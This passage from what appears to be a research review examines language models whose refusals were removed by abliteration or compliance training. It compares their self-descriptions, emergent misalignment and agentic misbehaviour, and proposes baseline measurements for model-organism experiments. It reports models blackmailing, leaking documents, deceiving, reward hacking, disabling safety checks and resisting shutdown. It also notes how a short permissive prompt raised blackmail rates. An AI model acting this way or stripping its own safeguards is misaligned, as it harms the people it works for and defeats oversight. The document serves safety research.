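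The models rated their own misalignment on six pairs of traits, such as good or evil and honest or dishonest. The average rating rose from 0.04 in the original models to 0.53 after the bad training, then fell to 0.19 after realignment. The next table gives harmfulness scores on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the three model sizes. The original models scored 0.07 for the harmfulness of their answers and 0 for harmful intentions.

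| Measure | Trivia, misaligned | Trivia, realigned | Code, misaligned | Code, realigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Harmful intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Self-rated harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Neither set of training data described what the assistant is like, but the models' self-ratings still changed along with their behavior. This is good evidence that harmless self-descriptions don't always persist when the rest of the model changes.

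Realignment improved the trivia models' self-descriptions more than their behavior. Their stated intentions recovered about 90% of the way to the original level, but the harmfulness of their answers recovered only about 44%. The gap comes from the two smaller models. The full-size GPT-4.1's harmfulness score fell from 0.80 to 0.18, which implies an average of about 0.55 for the smaller models after realignment. This score counts only the worst of ten answers to each prompt, so it isn't directly comparable with a self-rating. Even so, the smaller models clearly combined harmless self-descriptions with fairly harmful behavior, a result nobody had set out to produce.

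#### A moral questionnaire

Vaugrante and colleagues also gave the models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to measure how much people value six areas of morality: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate 36 statements from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). The researchers rescaled the results so that −0.5 means strong agreement with the moral leanings the original model reported, and 0.5 means the opposite leanings.

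The trivia models' score moved from −0.17 to 0.09 when they were misaligned and to −0.30 when they were realigned. By this measure, the realigned models were more committed to the original's values than the original was, although their answers were still more harmful. The code models' score moved in the wrong direction, from −0.17 to −0.29, as their conduct got worse. Vaugrante and colleagues attribute some of this to ambiguous statements in the questionnaire. A researcher who had only the questionnaire would have concluded that training on insecure code improved the models' values.

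Kabir and Tiganj gave personality questionnaires to their stripped models, with similarly mixed results. Harmful fine-tuning shifted the answers most. Abliteration and reward training had milder effects, which differed between Qwen and Llama.

#### Misaligned models and stripped models

Emergent misalignment and the loss of refusal are different changes, and results about one don't carry over to the other. A model that has only lost its refusals gives harmful content when a user asks for it. A broadly misaligned model may also give bad advice or express hostile aims to a user who asked for neither. Its training repeatedly rewards wrong or careless answers, and one plausible explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model comes to play a different sort of character. If so, it answers questions about its values as that character would.

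Abliteration gives the model no examples from which to learn a new character, and it doesn't target what the model has learned to say about itself. Harmful fine-tuning does show the model an assistant complying with terrible requests, and the effect on its self-description probably depends on whether those answers read as obliging or malicious. So the shifting self-ratings in GPT-4.1 are compatible with the fixed ones in abliterated Qwen and Llama, because the GPT-4.1 ratings show only that a model's self-description can change, not that it changes whenever the model's behavior does.

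### Refusing to talk about oneself

A stripped model may also refuse to answer questions about itself, even when it answers harmful ones. In the Gemma 2 9B experiments described earlier, Khindkar and Povarova measured both kinds of refusal each time they switched off a set of features. The table gives the rates from their phrase-based classifier.

| Features switched off | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of questions about the model |
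|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Tied to harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Tied to questions about the model | 95% | 35% |

The samples are small, but the contrast between the last two rows is too large to be chance. The directions for the two kinds of refusal have a cosine of 0.25, so deleting one would leave about 97% of the other's length. Ordinary abliteration finds its direction using harmful requests, so it could easily miss refusals of the other kind. The separation isn't perfect, since switching off the features for harmful requests in a much later layer also made the model somewhat more forthcoming about itself.

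These prompts were requests for things like the system prompt and the model's safety rules, not its values, so they don't show how it would describe its character. One steering result comes closer. When Khindkar and Povarova added the direction for harmful requests while asking for the exact system prompt, the model's refusal included the sentence "I am programmed to be a harmless AI assistant," although they hadn't asked about harmlessness. That sentence seems to be part of the model's standard refusal, which it produces when its activations resemble those for a harmful request.

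Deleting the refusal direction can also make a model more likely to report on its internal state. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested this by adding a direction for a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations and asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of these injections before the deletion and 63.8% afterwards. It named the right concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Four other models also improved, by varying amounts, and deleting random directions mostly gave no such improvement.

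The proposed explanation is that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. Further training on answers that affirm such states also raised detection, which supports this explanation. But nobody asked these models what they value or how they would treat a harmful request, so the result doesn't show that abliteration makes a model more candid about its safety.

This seems to conflict with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that deleting the refusal direction removes a model's ability to tell forced answers from free ones. But the two tests measure different abilities, and in most of the models the edit made "yes" more likely, whether the question was "Did you mean to say that?" or "Do you detect an injected thought?" A general drift toward agreement can't explain everything, since false alarms rose far less than correct detections, and claims of intent didn't rise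 in two of Nguyen and colleagues' six models. Still, the drift is a hazard for anyone interviewing a stripped model, which might answer yes to "Do you refuse harmful requests?" simply because it says yes more often.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) raises the related problem that steering can change a model's self-report without showing that the report depends on the state it describes. The change shows only that the report depends on the representation that produces such reports. The injection experiment partly avoids this problem because the researchers know which concept they injected and can count false alarms. There is no such check when researchers ask an abliterated model whether it is harmless, so a change in its answer might mean only that the edit altered how it talks.

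### Three accounts of a harmless self-description

An abliterated model's description of itself as harmless might be true of most of what it does. Most people never ask for anything terrible, and a model that has lost only its refusals may treat them much as before. Some of its refusals may also be recoverable. When Kabir and Tiganj told their models to reflect on safety standards before answering, the average harmfulness of the reward-trained Qwen fell from 5.00 to 1.00 on a scale of 1 to 5. If that model predicted that it would refuse, the prediction would be true under those conditions.

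Of the harmfully fine-tuned models, only Qwen was largely unresponsive to this instruction, going from 4.8 to 4.1, though they describe the whole group that way. The fine-tuned Llama fell from 4.9 to 2.5, about as much as the reward-trained Llama, which fell from 5.00 to 2.70. The fine-tuned Llama's score on grade-school mathematics had also fallen, from 76.9% to 2.4%, so some of its apparent restraint may be incoherence.

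This account works for a general claim such as "I try to be helpful and avoid harm", but not for a claim to refuse harmful requests when the model answers most of them.

The description could instead be a memorized script, since developers train models in what to say about themselves. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) measures how 115 models deny having experiences or preferences, attributes the denials to training, and questions whether such models' reports about their own safety can be trusted. Models trained this way can still predict their refusals with up to 96% accuracy, so the denials alone don't show that their safety reports are unreliable. But the unprompted line about being a harmless assistant looks scripted. The GPT-4.1 results show that indirect training can override the script, which limits this account but doesn't refute it, because abliteration may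 not affect the script at all.

Or the model may not detect the change. It has no memory of the edit and, in a fresh conversation, no record of its recent answers. The poor unaided scores in the study by Yoshida and colleagues fit this account, as do the Llama models' invented histories, which are too varied to be a single script. The last two accounts are compatible, because a model with no information about the change would probably repeat what it learned to say before it.

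An experiment could separate them. A researcher would ask an abliterated model to describe itself in general and to predict how it would respond to specific harmful requests. The model would then answer those requests, and the researcher would ask both questions again with the model's answers still in its context.

- If the description is only a true generalization, the model should call itself harmless but predict from the start that it will comply with the specific requests.
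- If it failed to notice the change, it should predict refusals at first and correct itself once its own answers are in front of it.
- If it is reciting a script, the description should survive even the sight of those answers.

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), which studies misaligned models, uses two tasks that would strengthen the design. One asks the model to pick which of two described AI systems it is, so that it can't just recite a sentence. The other shows the model its own answers as if another model had written them. If a stripped model condemns an answer attributed to another model but excuses the same answer when it is presented as its own, it can recognize the harm but is wrong about itself.

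Until someone runs such a test, the most likely explanation for abliterated models that claim to refuse is that they repeat a script and fail to detect that they no longer refuse. Their self-reports are useless for checking whether refusals are gone, and a few direct requests would settle that anyway. Self-reports may be more useful later, when an experimenter trains a misaligned trait into a stripped model, because self-ratings like GPT-4.1's could give an early sign that the misalignment has spread. The experimenter should compare those ratings with the stripped model's ratings from just before that training, because removing refusals may already have changed how it answers.

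## Behavior when no one asks for harm

A model that helps with a fraud when a user asks might never suggest one unprompted. In most experiments, training a model to comply doesn't seem to make it broadly malicious, though it can cause narrow bad habits in ordinary conversations. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models trained to comply. Researchers have hardly tested abliterated models in situations where they could deceive, sabotage or blackmail on their own initiative.

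### Compliance training and insecure code

The first experiment on emergent misalignment included a control for this question. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. They asked the model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o gave none.

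A model can become compliant with harmful requests without becoming malicious. To test whether the insecure-code training had simply undone GPT-4o's safety training, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on conversations that included compliance with harmful requests. This copy accepted far more harmful requests than the insecure-code model but almost never gave misaligned answers to the open questions. The insecure-code model gave such answers even though it still refused most harmful requests.

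The control used one set of training data, most of it harmless, and other compliance training has had worse side effects. *It's Just a Small Weapon* cites earlier work by Khursheed, Sosis and Roger, who found that simple training against refusal produced emergent misalignment and an incoherent character, and that adding character training reduced both. The side effects therefore seem to depend on what else the model learns during compliance training.

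Controls can also have side effects. In another of Betley and colleagues' controls, the user asked for the insecure code for a class, which removed most of the misalignment. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models in which the same control was significantly more misaligned than the original model. Experimenters therefore need to measure the original model as well as the control.

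### GPT-4o without refusal training

OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o is a stronger test because OpenAI trained it to answer everything. Wang and colleagues gave it 44 prompts, such as requests for quick ways to make money or for help with a hangover. They counted 7% of its answers as misaligned, meaning that the answer showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

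About half of the misaligned answers recommended suicide to a user who had asked an ordinary question about a problem in their life. Most of the others were unrequested lists of insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. The model didn't show misalignment across the rest of the questions. A model that always failed three of the 44 prompts and always passed the others would score about 7%, so we can't tell from the average alone whether a model has a few severe faults or a mild general one.

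These faults still go beyond a loss of caution. The model's training had included answering requests for cruel insults and self-harm instructions, and it sometimes gave such content to people who hadn't asked for it. Wang and colleagues consider this a likely side effect of the helpful-only training. Betley and colleagues' compliance-trained model shows that willingness to help with harm need not spread to open-ended questions, but in Wang and colleagues' model it evidently spread a little.

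Further training could make the faults worse. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the helpful-only model on harmless human-written data, its misalignment score rose in some cases to three times its starting level, which would be about 21%. Most of the misaligned answers were still of the same few kinds. Fine-tuning on examples of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) had a similar effect. An experimenter who measured misalignment only after fine-tuning could conclude that the training had created a fault when it had only made an existing one worse.

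### Whether residual harmlessness protects a model

When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the helpful-only and safety-trained versions of GPT-4o on bad advice, both became broadly misaligned, to about the same degree. Training to refuse therefore gave no visible protection against this kind of fine-tuning.

The result is less informative about residual harmlessness, because both versions had plenty of it. Before the bad advice, the helpful-only model behaved acceptably on most of the 44 prompts without any training to refuse. Its good conduct did not prevent the later misalignment, but the experiment can't show whether a model with less residual harmlessness would have become more misaligned or changed faster.

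Tice and colleagues come closer to varying the remaining harmless behavior itself, because their four models had different pretraining data and different rates of misalignment before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each model on three sets of bad advice, about finance, medicine and extreme sports. All four became misaligned after training on each set, including the model whose pretraining contained extra documents about well-behaved AI. Those documents had lowered its misalignment before fine-tuning, but they gave no meaningful resistance to narrow fine-tuning on bad examples.

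Reinforcement learning may differ from fine-tuning, since it left the helpful-only version of o3-mini more misaligned than the safety-trained one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more when training uses the model's own answers. Fine-tuning supplies the bad answers, whereas reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model already sometimes gives.

As a hypothetical example, suppose training samples 16 answers to each prompt. If a model gives a malicious answer 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of the 16 is malicious is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. If it does so 10% of the time, the chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. If residual harmlessness kept malicious answers rare, training would have fewer of them to reinforce.

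That explanation is plausible but untested. Wang and colleagues used the latest version of each model that was still mostly coherent, so the two could have had different amounts of training, which would weaken the comparison.

It is also unclear which part of a model's earlier training would protect it. The title of OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* suggests that the protection comes from the character of a helpful assistant, which a helpful-only model may largely keep. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, models that learned to reward hack showed almost no other misalignment. A commenter on that post suggested that earlier safety training had separated reward hacking from malice inside the models. If so, learning to reward hack might have worse effects on a model whose refusals have been removed, but nobody seems to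 have tested this.

### Blackmail, sabotage, deception and shutdown

A model can also do harm while carrying out a task, not only in its answers to open questions. In the scenarios of Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a model has a harmless business goal at a fictional company. The scenario then reveals that a newer model will replace it, or that the company's plans conflict with its goal. At least some models from every developer tested resorted to acts such as blackmail or leaking documents when that was the only way to prevent the replacement or achieve the goal. These scenarios are a natural test for models whose refusals have been removed, because nobody asks for the harmful act.

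No published study appears to have run these tests on both an abliterated model and its original. *It's Just a Small Weapon* has the closest comparison, though it removed refusals only for harmful requests phrased as math problems. It used reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss-20b answer these while still refusing harmful requests phrased ordinarily. Within 60 training steps, the share of the math problems that got a seriously harmful answer rose from 8% to 82%.

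After this training, the model took harmful actions more often in Anthropic's scenarios, and so did three versions that had been through character training first. Yet their broad misalignment on open questions stayed near zero, so the researchers would have missed the change in conduct if they had asked only those questions. Wang and colleagues found something similar in models trained to reward hack. These models scored 0% on the 44 prompts but became more deceptive in other tests and more willing to disable safety checks.

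Lying about facts also rose in gpt-oss-20b after the compliance training, but barely in the character-trained versions. Character training may therefore have protected honesty even though it didn't prevent the harmful actions. But an increase in lying may not come from learning to comply, because lying also rose when two of the character-trained models went through reinforcement learning on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, from 18.6% to 25.2% in one and from 18.2% to 22.7% in the other. Each model had only one such run, but the increases are a reason to also train a control on harmless tasks.

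#### How often unmodified models misbehave

The misbehavior rate of a model whose refusals have been removed is hard to interpret without the original model's rate, because unmodified models differ so much. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* ran Anthropic's blackmail scenario on seven fairly small models. Gemma 3 12B blackmailed in 28% of runs, Ministral 8B in 18% and Llama 3.1 70B in 3%, while three models never did. If Gemma 3 12B still blackmailed in 28% of runs after its refusals were removed, the removal might not have affected this behavior.

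The prompt can matter as much as the model. Adding three lines that permitted the model to use any information it had, including personal information, raised the rate from 18% to 68% for Ministral and from 28% to 61% for Gemma. The low rates under the ordinary prompt therefore depended on a restraint that a short instruction could largely remove, even though both models still had their refusals. It would be useful to know whether abliteration removes this restraint too.

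Models vary similarly in other scenarios. In the game described in *Four Bridges* (2026), unmodified frontier models deceived other players without being told to, at rates from 6% to 100% (73% on average). *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a test in which 13 models learned partway through a series of questions that the next step would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions, and Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance. A result from one model with its refusals removed could therefore easily reflect its model family more than the removal.

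Refusals also affect the results of these tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tested whether Claude models would sabotage AI research, but two of the models often refused to help with the research. A model can't sabotage work it refuses to do, so removing its refusals could raise its sabotage rate without changing how it behaves when it agrees to help.

The judge is another source of error. In the same evaluation, a model judge flagged a small share of runs as sabotage, but human reviewers found that all of them were false alarms, mostly because the tested model had given a reasonable justification for a poor choice. If an edit made a model clumsier, a judge like this could raise more false alarms.

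### Using a stripped model as the starting point

If a researcher trains a trait such as concealing mistakes into a model whose refusals have been removed, how often the trait appears in testing depends on the trait itself, the harmless behavior that remains, any damage from removing the refusals, and the test.

#### Residue that hides a trait

*It's Just a Small Weapon* gives an example of earlier training masking a new behavior, although its models had kept their refusals. The researchers rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks, then tested them on tasks that were impossible to pass honestly. On one set of these tasks, the cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% in gpt-oss-20b and reached 52% and 13% in two character-trained models. On short written tasks unlike the training, the character-trained models cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b. A researcher who used only the written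 tasks could have concluded that the character-trained model with the 52% rate had barely learned to cheat.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't target traits implanted in training. The model may therefore show such a trait on tasks like those it was trained on and still behave well on other tasks.

#### Damage that imitates a trait

Abliteration can also make a model look dishonest. *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you* collects scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions whose popular answers are false. It lists drops in accuracy of 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points after abliteration for four models from the original work on refusal directions. The usual check, which compares the output probabilities of the edited and original models, doesn't detect this loss. The edited models might repeat more myths because they are worse at rejecting them, but a deception test could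 count these errors as lies.

Faults in how a model is stored or run can cause larger errors. Fafuła, who found changes in optimism and confidence after abliteration, first ran a pilot in which the two models were compressed with different software. Five attempts at the same prediction disagreed 45% of the time in the pilot and 5–9% of the time in the later, clean experiment. The pilot seemed to show that abliteration removed doubt, but the clean experiment overturned that finding.

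#### Null results

The trait may fail to appear because of residue or weak training, but also because the test is insensitive or the model is too small. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only 2 of 12 open models consistently developed emergent misalignment, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. But Wang and colleagues cite another study in which models with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, so size can't be the whole explanation. The training data and the point at which training stops also matter. In most cases in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, and stopping early prevented the misalignment.

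Superficial features of the data can also create or hide an effect. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models toward misalignment and back. The models seemed to recover quickly, but most of the rapid recovery disappeared once the researchers controlled for answer length. A control for a model organism should therefore match the trait's training examples in length and format.

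#### Baseline measurements

The following measurements would help separate these cases. Each should cover the original model, the stripped model and the stripped model after training, with the same prompts, judge and sampling settings.

- How often the model refuses, warns or evades within the test scenario itself. A low refusal rate on a standard list of harmful requests doesn't guarantee a low rate here.
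- How often it shows the target behavior, both as a share of all runs and as a share of the runs in which it attempts the task.
- How often it makes the same kind of error when it has nothing to gain. A matched task of this sort estimates the damage from the edit.
- What a control does after training on the same prompts with well-behaved answers. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) follows this design in four model families, with secure code as the control for insecure code.
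- How often the model mentions that it may be in a test. Claude misbehaved less in Anthropic's scenarios when it stated that it was in a test, and stripping or further training could change how often a model thinks so.
- How many of the judge's labels are wrong, based on people reading a sample of flagged and unflagged runs from every model.

Self-ratings like those that Vaugrante and colleagues collected could be a cheap addition.

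#### A hypothetical example

All the numbers here are invented. A researcher wants a model that hides its mistakes from users. Each model does 400 runs of a task in which it makes an error and then reports on its work. In a second task, it writes similar reports when there is no error to hide.

| Model | Runs refused | Deceptive reports | False reports with nothing to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 160 | 12 (3%) | 2% |
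| Stripped | 0 | 36 (9%) | 6% |
| Stripped, then trained on honest reports | 0 | 40 (10%) | 6% |
| Stripped, then trained to hide mistakes | 0 | 88 (22%) | 6% |

The original model made 12 deceptive reports in the 240 runs it attempted, a rate of 5%. If it would have behaved the same way in the runs it refused, removing refusals alone accounts for 2 points of the 19-point rise between the first and last rows. A researcher who compared only those two rows would credit the training with the whole rise.

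The rate among attempted runs then rises from 5% to 9% after stripping. False reports rise by the same 4 points when the model has nothing to hide, so the edit most likely made its reports less accurate. The further 1-point difference after training on honest reports could easily be due to chance. The remaining 12 points are the best estimate of the implanted trait's effect, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 17 points if the runs are independent.

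Suppose the last model had given deceptive reports in only 11% of runs. With 400 runs per model and a control at 10%, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 to 7 points, so it could easily miss a small effect. The researcher should first test the model on new examples that closely resemble the training data. If it rarely hides mistakes there either, the training was probably too weak.

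If the trained model hides 70% of its mistakes on those examples, it has learned the behavior but doesn't show it in the main test. The researcher could then give both this model and the control a permissive instruction like the one in the blackmail experiment. If the rate of hidden mistakes rises to 40% in the trained model and 12% in the control, something was holding the trait back, and residual harmlessness is a good candidate. If the rate rises to 40% in both, the instruction itself is causing the deception.

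To test more directly whether the remaining warnings, objections and evasions suppress the trait, the researcher could give the same training to several versions of the model whose refusals were removed in different ways and which retain different amounts of this behavior. If the trait appears more often in the versions that retain less, and all versions have similar error rates on the second task, the remaining behavior was probably suppressing the trait. Each version needs several training runs, because 400 answers from one trained model don't show how much the result would vary between runs.
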